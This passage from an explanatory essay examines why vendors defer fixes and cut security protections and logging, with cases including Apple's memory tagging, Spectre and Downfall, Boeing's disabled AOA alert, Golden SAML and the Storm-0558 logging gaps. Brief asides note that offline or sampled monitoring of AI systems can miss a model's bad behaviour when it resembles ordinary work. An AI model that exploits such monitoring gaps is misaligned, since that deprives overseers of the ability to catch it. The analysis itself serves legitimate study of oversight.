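Szekeres and colleagues observed that protections built into the processor have almost no overhead, but they set the idea aside because they thought it unrealistic to add new hardware features. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes a protection built into the processor that is on by default in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air.

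When a program asks for a small block of memory, the system marks the block with a secret tag, and the program needs the same tag to use the block. The processor compares the tags at every access, and the system can shut the program down if they differ. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so the processor catches a program that runs past the end of one block. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a block, which catches many temporal errors.

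Apple still gave up some chip area, processor speed and memory for this checking. It reduced the number of tag checks by separating data of different types in software, so the hardware has to protect only the smaller blocks that this separation can't. Apple then estimated how much checking its operating system would need and designed the chip to handle it. The company calls the effect on performance minimal but gives no percentage.

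In the inequality, Apple turned much of the running cost into engineering cost, which it can spread over every phone it sells. The work took five years, and the security firm Calif guesses in *First public kernel memory corruption* that Apple spent billions of dollars. A company that sells software for other firms' processors couldn't have done this by itself. Owners of older iPhones get only the software part of the protection.

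Apple also rejected asynchronous tag checking, which is less demanding but reports a mismatch slightly after the program has used the memory. As with offline monitoring of an AI system, the report may come too late to prevent the damage. Apple insisted on checking tags before a memory access takes effect, although it describes this as extremely demanding on the hardware.

The protection was mainly meant to stop commercial spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and targets so few people that the expected loss for an average iPhone owner is tiny. Apple may have wanted to protect its reputation, to prevent the large harm to each victim, or both. The protection isn't absolute, as Calif's work on corrupting protected memory showed in May 2026.

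### Processor flaws

Processors use speculative execution to save time. When the next instruction depends on a value that hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts which instruction it will be and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain, such as the data it fetched into its fast local memory. An attacker can time later memory accesses to find these traces and work out secret data from them. Even a bounds check, which is meant to stop a program from reading past the end of a list, may not prevent this, because the processor can predict that the check will pass and read past the end before the check is complete.

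Two such flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in January 2018. Downfall, which affects instructions that Intel processors use to handle many numbers at once, followed in August 2023. Software updates can reduce the danger, but they work partly by stopping the processor from guessing or by making it wait, so they remove some of the speed gained from speculation.

The slowdown depends heavily on what the computer is doing, and the figures that attract attention are usually the worst cases. Customers who sued Intel said the Downfall patch slowed processors by up to 50%, which would make a task take twice as long. Removing the Spectre mitigations from one piece of software for Intel's graphics processors made some computing tasks up to 20% faster, which means the mitigations had slowed those tasks by up to 17% (1/1.2 is about 83% of full speed). Neither figure is an average, so they can't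 be compared directly with Google's 0.3%.

One variant of Spectre went without a general fix in consumer operating systems for years. Apple says this is because the general mitigations take a prohibitive amount of processor time. For its new iPhones, it designed a narrower mitigation that makes the flaw much harder to use against memory tags and takes almost no processor time.

#### What the Downfall plaintiffs alleged

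The customers sued in November 2023. *Class Action Alleges Intel Sold Billions of Defective CPUs with Security Flaws* reports the complaint's claim that two researchers had separately warned in 2018 that these instructions were open to the same type of attack as Spectre and Meltdown. The plaintiffs alleged that Intel did nothing, then sold three more generations of chips without redesigning them.

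If this is true, Downfall was a known defect for five years before the public heard of it. The evidence is firmer from August 24, 2022, when the researcher who discovered Downfall reported it to Intel, according to the researcher's site, *Downfall* (2023). Intel and the researcher then kept it secret for almost a year while Intel prepared a patch. A one-year delay to patch a hardware flaw is much easier to defend than five years of selling chips with a flaw that outsiders had described. However, Intel may not have known quite the same thing at both dates, since a warning about a type of attack is less specific than a working demonstration.

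The court never decided which account was right. Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed the first complaint in August 2024 but let the plaintiffs amend it. According to Courthouse News' *Intel ducks class action false advertising claims over slow CPUs* (2025), he dismissed the nationwide claims under California law for good in 2025. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that they relied on a misleading Intel statement when they bought their computers, or that the defect was central to what a processor does, since the chips still worked. Claims under the laws of Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota survived because Intel hadn't argued adequately against them. The plaintiffs then had to choose between pursuing those claims and asking for a final judgment they could appeal.

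Intel had already defeated a class action in which customers also alleged that the company had known about security flaws in its processors and failed to disclose or mitigate them. Intel won a final dismissal in July 2022, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court dismisses class claims related to cyber vulnerability embargo* (2022). Neither case suggests that Intel had much reason to expect damages large enough to change the result of the inequality.

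#### Dropping protections for speed

In 2025, Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, decided to remove some security protections from Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculations. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that Canonical planned the change for Ubuntu 25.10 and that Intel agreed with it. Intel's own downloadable packages already left these protections out because they reduced performance.

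Canonical engineer Shane McKee, quoted in Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations*, said the extra layer no longer improved security enough to justify the slowdown. The kernel already had its own Spectre mitigations, and users with a modified kernel that lacked them would see a warning. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with the decision in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). Club386 is more cautious and notes that removing the mitigations could open new routes of attack.

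This case fits the inequality fairly well. Canonical and Intel weighed a large slowdown against a benefit that the kernel's protections had made small. A protection that reduces performance by 17% may be worth keeping if it is the only defense, but not if it duplicates another one. But the argument depends on the kernel's mitigations covering every attack that the removed ones would have stopped, and nobody can be sure of that for attacks that researchers haven't discovered yet.

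### What happened when the cost fell

Google's experience suggests that the actual slowdown from a protection only partly explains when vendors adopt it. The company put off bounds checks because of how much it believed they would slow its software, and learned the real figure only when its engineers tried them. Yasuda notes that Microsoft's C++ library had added such checks long before. It is hard to say when the slowdown became small enough for Google to accept, since nobody there had measured it across the company's services earlier, but Google may have kept believing the checks were too slow for years after that stopped being true.

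The slowdown also shrank partly because companies had already decided to deploy the protection. Google found the unnecessary check while monitoring how hardening affected its services. Apple designed its chip around the tag checks it intended to run. In both cases, the company decided to protect users before the last reductions in slowdown, so vendors who wait cannot assume the slowdown will shrink on its own.

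Incidents have mattered most for processors. After Spectre, Meltdown and Downfall became public, vendors released mitigations that could slow some tasks by far more than 10%. The threshold that Szekeres and colleagues found applies better to protections against undiscovered bugs. When a flaw is public and working attack code exists, the expected loss is high enough that vendors will accept a slowdown they would otherwise have refused. Google's hardening doesn't seem to have needed such an incident, though Yasuda lists growing industry awareness among the things that helped. Apple was responding to a steady series of spyware attacks.

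No large buyer forced either company to act, but both were unusually well placed to adopt a protection once they knew its overhead was acceptable. Google runs the services it hardened, so it pays for the extra computing but also saves on crashes, debugging and break-ins. Its share of the loss, s, is much higher than that of a vendor whose software runs on other people's machines. Apple controls the chip, the operating system and the phone, so it could reduce the overhead in ways that a software vendor could not. Other companies might not respond to the same reduction in overhead.

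How many people a protection reached seems to have depended most on whether it was on by default. Arm, which designs the processor architecture used in most phones, published its memory-tagging scheme in 2019. Google then offered it on Android only to people who joined a program for users at high risk. Apple turned its version on for every buyer of a new iPhone, but only after spending heavily to make that practical. A protection that needs little computation is much easier to turn on for everyone, so we can expect wider use of AI classifiers as they need less, but someone still has to turn them on by default.

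C++ will soon provide a better test of whether slowdown keeps companies from using safety checks. Dargo (2026) explains in *C++26* that the new language standard includes library hardening, and that all three major implementations of the library already had hardened modes. Varlamov and Dionne's proposal left the method of turning the checks on to each compiler and library. Many companies will therefore have access to the same low-overhead protection without needing Google's servers or Apple's chips. If they leave it off, slowdown will be a poor explanation.

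## When the harm falls on someone other than the vendor

Most vendors, unlike Google with its own servers, bear only a small share of the losses their defects cause. This share is the term s in the fix-or-defer inequality. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. If thieves exploit a flaw in a hospital's records system, patients suffer much of the harm, but they didn't choose the software and can't switch to another vendor's.

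### What keeps the vendor's share small

Customers who know what a bug will cost them can make the vendor bear that loss by paying less for the software. The browser bug that discards half-written forms costs each user $3 over three years. If the vendor sold the browser and buyers knew about the bug, they would pay about $3 less for it, and the vendor would bear the whole loss. But buyers have no good way to measure security, according to the Purdue University lecture slides *Market Failure for Secure Software*. A careful vendor therefore can't charge more than a careless one. According to the same slides, vendors also face no liability, and a patch costs far less than a recall.

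Licence terms reduce the share further. A typical software licence supplies the program "as is" and limits damages to what the customer paid, so a firm that paid $500 for a program and lost $50,000 through a fault could recover at most 1% of its loss. Many victims never sue. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* cites research in which only 4% of reported data breaches led to litigation in US federal courts. Such suits may target the organization that lost the data instead of the company that wrote the software.

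The inequality shows how small s has to be before a vendor defers a worthwhile fix. If the vendor bears the same share of the harm from a regression as of the harm from the bug, the break-even share is

s* = (E + N·k·T) / (N·q·L·T − b·B′)

where B′ is the full cost of a regression to everyone. In the browser example, this is $26,000/($600,000 − $180,000), or about 6.2%, slightly more than the 5% that the vendor bears.

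If each failure cost users $20 instead of $2, the break-even share would fall to about 0.45%. A small share can therefore easily explain why vendors defer moderately useful fixes. It doesn't explain as well why a vendor would skip a cheap fix when the harm is enormous, unless the vendor also underestimates the harm or the fix threatens its sales.

### The AOA Disagree alert

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The AOA Disagree alert should appear on the pilots' display when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This monitor tells the crew that a sensor may be wrong but corrects nothing. Boeing made the alert standard on the previous 737 model in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and kept it for the MAX. Boeing also sold an optional dial, the AOA indicator, which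 showed the angle itself. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had the dial.

The alert stopped working because of a regression, which the 2020 report on the 737 MAX by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces to a fix by Rockwell Collins, the supplier that wrote the display software. Boeing had told Collins in November 2014 that the alert should not depend on the optional dial. In May 2015, Boeing complained that the alert could appear even when a sensor had no valid reading. Collins made the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. This solved the problem but disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested and accepted the change, and apparently nobody there noticed the side effect for two years.

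#### The decision to wait

Boeing discovered the defect during tests in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. Systems engineers, pilots and other specialists reviewed it and concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety. In a statement reprinted by ASDNews (2019), Boeing later said that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and other primary instruments, and that the alert only supplements these. The company put off the fix until the next update of the display software, planned for the third quarter of 2020, according to KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed to the delay.

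Boeing told Collins about the defect immediately, but not the airlines or the FAA itself. In October 2017, one employee suggested a bulletin to tell pilots that they might not have a working alert. A colleague preferred a less formal notice, because the company didn't consider the defect a safety issue. Boeing drafted that notice but never sent it. In August 2018, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

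Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. About 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft delivered by then lacked a working alert. Boeing told the FAA about the defect only after the crash, and says its senior leaders also first learned of it then. In a November 6 bulletin, Boeing told pilots that the alert worked only with the optional dial, but presented this as a feature of the aircraft, not a fault.

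Boeing then brought the fix forward. It sent Collins new requirements on November 14, and the FAA certified the new software a little over three months later, on February 25, 2019. The original plan would have taken about three years. Waiting for a scheduled update would probably have saved Boeing the expense of separate testing and certification, but Boeing clearly could have fixed the software much sooner.

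The deferral seems to have depended more on the estimate of harm than on s, the vendor's share of it. If reviewers put the loss from a missing alert at zero, the vendor's share makes no difference. But this doesn't explain why Boeing didn't tell airlines about the defect, since a notice would have cost almost nothing. An airline that knew could have ordered the dial, which would have made the alert work, or told its mechanics to compare the sensors. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial airplanes told Congress in 2019 that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't notified its customers.

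#### Whether the alert would have mattered

Both MAX crashes involved MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down when a single sensor reported too high an angle of attack. The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, more than twice the alert's threshold. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crew regained control by cutting power to the motor that moved the horizontal part of the tail.

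A working alert would probably have helped most after that flight. KNKT thinks the crew would most likely have recorded the alert in the maintenance log. Its repair instructions required mechanics to check the sensor's readings, which would have exposed the error. The instructions for the airspeed and altitude warnings that did appear required no such check. Boeing's reviewers had taken into account the aircraft's other maintenance alerts, such as those for a stuck or bent sensor, but these did not lead anyone to the faulty part.

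The evidence that the missing alert mattered is weaker for the fatal flight itself. KNKT found that its absence made it harder for the pilots to diagnose the failure, but they already faced several warnings at once, and the alert had no associated corrective action. In December 2018, a Boeing safety board again concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue, and an FAA board reached a similar conclusion two months later. KNKT's strongest evidence concerns maintenance, so the boards could be right about pilots in flight and still have underestimated the alert's value.

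The alert would probably have made less difference to the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. The plane's left sensor began giving false readings about 10 seconds after the pilots raised the nose for takeoff, too late for a mechanic to fix it. Ethiopia's final report still lists the missing alert as a contributing factor, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, disputes other parts of that report and believes an impact, most likely with a bird, broke off the sensor's vane.

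In a November 2021 letter, published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure as *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, congressional investigators said they had highlighted the missing alert as a failure of accountability and oversight. Even they did not claim that it made the aircraft unsafe. FAA rules required every MAX to have a working alert because the alert was part of the approved design, whether or not safety required it. More than four years after Boeing discovered the defect, the committee still knew of no FAA action against the company for delivering aircraft without a working alert.

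### The weakness Andrew Harris reported

Boeing's reviewers thought the harm was negligible. If Andrew Harris's account, which ProPublica published in 2024, is correct, managers at Microsoft agreed that a weakness was serious but put off fixing it, partly because the fix would have hurt sales.

Harris worked on a Microsoft team that responded to break-ins at important customers. While investigating one in 2016, he found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a product that let employees sign in once to use nearly all their work programs. The product ran on the customer's own server and issued digital passes that cloud services accepted as proof of identity. An attacker who broke into that server could copy the key used to sign the passes and forge one for any employee. The forged passes looked genuine, so the attacker left little trace. Harris learned in 2018 that the forged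 passes also got past multifactor authentication, which asks for further proof of identity such as a texted code.

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which triages vulnerability reports, declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, and that this server was the "security boundary", a term the center had not formally defined at the time. Former employees said the center received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and was always understaffed. Dustin Childs, who had worked there, said that because of the shortage, people learned to look for a way to reach "won't fix".

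Harris proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until it had a permanent solution, a step that required hardly any engineering. He says the product managers agreed that the problem was huge but refused to move quickly. One of them, Mark Morowczynski, objected that a public warning would alert attackers. According to Harris, he also said the change would stop federal employees from using their smart cards to access the cloud and could cost Microsoft a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. The change would also have removed an advantage over a rival, Okta, whose customers had to sign in twice. Harris recalls Morowczynski calling it a business decision, not a technical one.

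The engineering cost E in the inequality was therefore small, but the running cost was high. Turning the feature off would have inconvenienced users every day and lost Microsoft sales. Some of this was a real cost to society, so even a vendor that bore every loss might have hesitated to turn the feature off for everyone. A warning would have let each customer decide. Harris privately warned the New York Police Department, which chose to turn the feature off.

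The objection about alerting attackers became much weaker in 2017, when the security firm CyberArk published and demonstrated the technique, which it called Golden SAML. Another firm, Mandiant, released tools for it in March 2019. Harris says he kept raising the issue until he left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attacks became public. Russian hackers had entered many networks through tampered updates to SolarWinds software and used the sign-in weakness to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed, and in 2022 began offering a permanent alternative.

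Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus, and that it weighs disruption to customers, how easily attackers can exploit a weakness, and the available mitigations. The point about consensus has some support, since CyberArk's own researcher recalls that security experts from several companies dismissed the technique when the firm described it to them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He said the technique appeared in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified (nine cases), but acknowledged that there were certainly other victims.

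The evidence for the commercial motive is weaker than the evidence that Harris gave a warning. Three former colleagues remember his complaints from the time, and a police official confirmed meeting with him. But the remarks about the Pentagon contract and Okta come from Harris, who went on to work for a competitor, and the managers he names did not comment. His account also fits mixed motives, since disruption to federal employees would have been a problem for both Microsoft and its customer.

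### How much of the loss comes back

Vendors can also lose a great deal through damaged reputations, angry customers and recalls. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, led regulators to ground the aircraft and cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). In 2021, Boeing also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

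Such losses should affect a vendor's decisions even when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a crash would cost the manufacturer $10 billion, and a working alert would reduce the chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The alert would be worth $1 million to the manufacturer, regardless of the victims' losses. But this affects the manufacturer's decision only if it believes the alert reduces the risk. Boeing's reviewers did not think the alert made the aircraft safer, so the prospect of a ruinous crash gave them no reason to hurry.

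Share prices give a rough measure of the damage from less dramatic failures. Telang and Wattal, in *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, collected reports of vulnerabilities from national newspapers and industry sources, and found that the vendor's shares fell about 0.6% on average. For a company worth $10 billion, this is $60 million, more than enough to pay for most patches. However, flaws that reach a national newspaper are probably worse than average. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) describes a study by the security firm McAfee, which found that Microsoft's shares routinely dipped on the days it released patches, but that the dips were fairly small and short-lived.

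These figures can't be converted directly into s, which also depends on how much customers lost. A $60 million fall in the vendor's value would put s at about 6% if the flaw cost customers $1 billion, but at 60% if it cost them $100 million. The vendor's value falls only if the flaw becomes known, so a vendor that expects a flaw to stay secret may do better by saying nothing than by announcing it with a fix.

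Microsoft's shares rose 106% between the disclosure of the SolarWinds attacks and ProPublica's article, and the company won part of the Pentagon contract, so the attacks clearly did not ruin it. But much of the rise came from cloud computing and AI, and nobody knows how much higher the shares would have gone without the attacks.

Large customers have more power than individual users, but they tend to use it to reduce costs they can see. At both Boeing and Microsoft, an important customer's demand for convenience or low costs worked against a safety measure. In 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's wider goal of sparing pilots simulator training limited some safety features, including a backup calculation of airspeed.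 Microsoft left single sign-on alone partly because the federal government depended on smart cards.

Even when a loss falls on the company, it may not affect the people who decide on the fix. Microsoft once got its product units to fix more bugs by charging them for support calls. Former employees told ProPublica that by the time Harris reported the sign-in weakness, product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response center from 2016, said people in the cloud division were promoted for new features, not for fixing security bugs. For a manager there, s could be close to zero even if a serious breach would cost Microsoft a great deal.

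## Why logging is cut in ordinary software, and why its value is hard to see

Logging costs money every month but has little visible benefit as long as nothing goes wrong, whereas a manager who pays for a bug fix can point to the bug. The expense is also much easier to measure than the benefit, and engineers have several ways to reduce the cost.

### What a log costs

Suppose an online shop records every payment. Its program uses processor time to assemble each entry and write it to disk, then sends it over the network to a central storage system, which may keep it for months. That system also needs an index to find one customer's payment among billions, and the index takes up more space. The shop pays for all this whether or not anyone reads the entry.

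Most logging software grades entries by severity, from routine "debug" details to errors, so a team can save money by keeping only the serious ones. But it then loses the record of the harmless-looking steps that led to a failure. A team can also record only a random fraction of requests (sampling) or delete old entries sooner (shortening retention).

Storage alone can be a large expense. *Cybersecurity*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes an agency that collected over 7 terabytes of log data a day and kept them for a year. To comply with new federal rules, it would have had to collect 70 terabytes a day. If it still kept them for a year, its stored logs would grow from about 2,600 terabytes to 26,000. At an invented price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage would rise from about $600,000 a year to $6.1 million. People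 also have to manage and analyze the data, and one agency expected to need a team three times as large.

### One request in 1,024

Google's tracing system, Dapper, is an early, well-documented example of how engineers limit this overhead. A single web search at Google could involve thousands of machines, so an engineer who noticed slow searches often couldn't tell which service was at fault. Dapper gives a request an ID that travels with it from service to service. Each service records when its part of the work began and ended, and Dapper joins these records into a trace of the whole request.

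Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, measured how tracing affected Google's web search.

| Requests traced | Change in average delay | Change in searches handled |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

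Tracing one request in 16 had no detectable effect on delay or the number of searches handled, though those measurements could be off by 2.5% and 0.15% respectively. The first version Google put into service nevertheless traced only one request in 1,024.

Storage was part of the reason Google kept fewer traces. Even after sampling, its machines produced more than a terabyte of traces a day, and engineers wanted to keep them for at least two weeks. Google discarded some of the sampled traces before they reached the central store. Making the traces searchable also required a lot of storage, since an index took up only 26% less space than the traces themselves. Google dropped a separate index of individual machines because too few people used it to justify the storage.

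A low sampling rate also made it easier to leave Dapper on everywhere. Its designers worried that the owners of fast services would switch off anything that slowed those services down. A few did switch tracing off, usually because they feared the overhead. Each time, measurements showed that the overhead was too small to matter, and tracing was turned back on. Google's engineers had similar fears about bounds checks, and those fears also turned out to be exaggerated.

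Dapper also left out some data for privacy rather than to reduce overhead. Recording the contents of messages between services would have made the traces more useful, but it could have exposed private data to engineers who had no right to see it. Dapper therefore recorded only the names of the operations unless a programmer chose to add more.

### What sampling misses

Google built Dapper mainly to find slow services, and sampling suits that purpose. In a busy service, a pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times, so a small sample will contain it. Rare failures are different. If a system records each request with probability r and a failure happens n times, the chance of recording it at least once is

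1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a failure affects one request in a million, and sampling records one request in 1,024. A service with a billion requests a day fails 1,000 times a day and has a 62% chance of recording at least one failure on the first day. A service with a million requests a day fails once a day and has only a 1.4% chance of recording a failure within two weeks. It would need 710 days, almost two years, to have an even chance of recording one. If records are kept for two weeks, someone would have to notice the failure within that time, before its record is deleted.

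Sigelman and colleagues knew that sampling could miss important events in services with little traffic. Google was moving from tracing a set fraction of requests to targeting a set number of traces per second, so that these services could record every request.

Another remedy is to keep the full record of any request that ends in an error. This works when the software detects that something went wrong, but it doesn't help against an intruder who logs in with valid-looking credentials, because every request succeeds. AI developers that review a sample of transcripts face the same difficulty if a model's bad behavior looks like ordinary work.

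### The Storm-0558 intrusion

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with links to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge digital passes, as the SolarWinds attackers had done. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and company mailboxes too.

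#### Who had the records

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, the State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", that used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. State's rules compared the programs opening mailboxes with the ones that normally did so. On June 16, the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but State investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

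State had the log only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 license, which included a premium auditing product. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. The log alone wasn't enough, because it is so large that few organizations analyzed it in detail. State's analysts drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access to write the rule.

The Commerce Department didn't have the license and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logs, but it couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. It first told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on June 21, but other logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Victims in Britain also lacked the fuller logs, so investigators there struggled to check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

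The standard practice of keeping logs for only 30 days also left the start of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to May 15, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier.

#### What Microsoft could not find out

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, including an insider and a quantum computer, and still had no answer when the board finished its review. It suspected a connection with a 2021 break-in, when the same group used an engineer's account to enter Microsoft's network, but had no logs that showed the key leaving. Without knowing how the hackers got the key, nobody could be sure that Microsoft had closed their route or that they hadn't taken other keys.

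Better logs alone would not have prevented the intrusion, and the board blamed a series of errors at Microsoft. One was putting off the automatic replacement of consumer signing keys. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure led to a major outage. It had automated the job for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but hadn't done so by 2023. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. In terms of the fix-or-defer inequality, Microsoft avoided the risk of another outage and underestimated the harm from an old key.

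#### Free logs

The board wrote that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop". It wanted cloud companies to give customers free records of all access to their data and to keep those records for at least six months. For signing keys, it recommended keeping access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards.

Microsoft had already started to change its policy. In its July 2023 announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of record. It also doubled their default retention from 90 to 180 days. The logs took longer to arrive. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*, selected federal agencies tested them for six months before Microsoft offered them to every agency that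 used its auditing product. In a notice to customers, Microsoft scheduled the general release of MailItemsAccessed for late June to mid-September 2024, at least a year after State's alert. Premium customers still get longer retention, one year by default and up to ten as an option.

Overhead only partly explains why most victims lacked the log. Microsoft could produce it, since it did so for premium customers and later for everyone. Collecting it for all customers costs money, but holding it back also helped Microsoft sell a more expensive license. Without knowing what the log costs Microsoft, we can't tell how much of the price was profit. The timing suggests that the intrusion changed Microsoft's decision. Once customers and officials blamed Microsoft for the missing records, it bore more of the loss.

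### The federal logging mandate

The US government had tried to improve its logs two years before the intrusion. In August 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-21-31. The memorandum sorted logging requirements by how critical they were and gave agencies until August 2023 to meet them all.

Three of the 23 civilian agencies that GAO examined met that deadline. Another three had reached the basic tier, and the other 17 were still at tier 0, rated "not effective". Officials at 17 of the 23 agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 cited the need for more storage. Twelve had trouble with old or complicated technology, and eight with staffing. Two years was too short to obtain the money for people, licenses and tools. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years without enough additional money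 for contractors.

These results make the agencies' logging look worse than it was. An agency stayed at tier 0 until every one of its systems met the basic requirements, and one agency was still there with 98% of the work done. The State Department was at tier 0 in August 2023, two months after it had detected the Storm-0558 intrusion in its logs, and so was Commerce, which had missed the same intrusion. The score was based on requirements met, so agencies got no credit for a rule like Big Yellow Taxi.

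OMB rescinded the mandate on May 22, 2026. In the memorandum that replaced it, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) credits M-21-31 with improving agencies' basic capabilities. But he writes that some requirements, such as retaining vast amounts of data without clear use, were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. This is an unusually direct case of a government cutting logging because of overhead.

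The new rules tell agencies to prioritize logs that help them spot attacks as they happen or investigate them afterwards. Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, which should reduce the all-or-nothing problem. The deadlines depend on when the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its technical guidance. It did so on August 20, 2026, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Agencies therefore had to submit plans by November 18. They have until December 18 to reach the basic level and until July 6, 2027, to reach the advanced level, where the required logs must cover at least 90% of a system's listed equipment.

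The memorandum is inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs. It sets a minimum of six months for immediately searchable logs and a year for retrievable ones, but the advanced level requires only three months of searchable logs. The six-month requirement appears at the "optimal" level, which has no deadline, so an agency could meet every deadline and still fall short of the minimum.

CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst fears the change could do harm. A shorter list of useful logs may well be better than a long one that most agencies can't afford, but only if agencies know in advance which logs they will need. In early 2023, most organizations would probably have left MailItemsAccessed off such a list.

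### What a monitor is worth

A monitor's benefit can be put in the same form as the benefit of a bug fix. Suppose a company has q incidents a year on average, a monitor has probability d of catching each one in time, and early action then averts harm worth A. The company bears a share s of that harm. The records also help it make better decisions later, which is worth I a year. If the monitor's total overhead is C a year, it pays for itself when

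s·q·d·A + I > C

Suppose a company bears all of its own losses and suffers a serious break-in once every five years, so q is 0.2. A monitor that catches half of these break-ins and saves $2 million each time is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million = $200,000 a year, before counting any better decisions it leads to. The company should therefore buy it for $150,000.

But the company has to estimate q from its own records, and without the monitor it may notice only one break-in in ten, perhaps because a customer complains. On average it would then record 0.02 break-ins a year, and the monitor would seem worth $20,000. In any five-year period, the company has about a 90% chance of recording no break-ins, which would make the monitor seem worthless.

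A clean incident record is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a company notices a fraction v of its incidents and has recorded none in n years, the highest incident rate consistent with its record at 95% confidence is about 3/(v·n) a year. After five clean years, that limit is 0.6 incidents a year for a company that notices every incident, and six a year for one that notices one in ten. In June 2023, hackers had been in the Commerce Department's email for more than two weeks without its noticing, and it learned of them only because another department had bought a better log.

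The monitor can also make the company look worse. In the example, the company would notice 55% of its break-ins instead of 10%, assuming it still hears about a tenth of those the monitor misses. The number of recorded break-ins would rise more than fivefold without any increase in attacks. A manager who is judged on that number has a reason not to buy the monitor.

Missing records also reduce the apparent value of I. Suppose the company could fix a weakness for $100,000, which would save it $30,000 if attackers rarely use the weakness and $500,000 if they often do. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that they often do, so it expects the fix to save $77,000 and leaves the weakness open. A log that showed in time how often attackers use the weakness would let the company pay for the fix only when it was worthwhile, for an average gain of $40,000, even if the log itself never stopped an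 attack. But if the company has come to believe, after years of empty records, that the chance is only 1%, the log seems to be worth just $4,000.

A company with a clean record shouldn't always buy a monitor, because it may really have had no incidents. A cheaper way to find out more is to log everything for a few randomly chosen weeks, although this may still miss very rare events. The company can also stage attacks on itself, estimate v from the share its staff notice, and use that to correct its estimate of q. A company that notices two of ten realistic staged attacks should suspect that it has had about five times as many real ones as it has recorded.

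### Repenning and Sterman's capability trap

Even an organization that knows prevention is worthwhile may neglect it. MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001), drawing on case studies of companies that tried to improve how they work.

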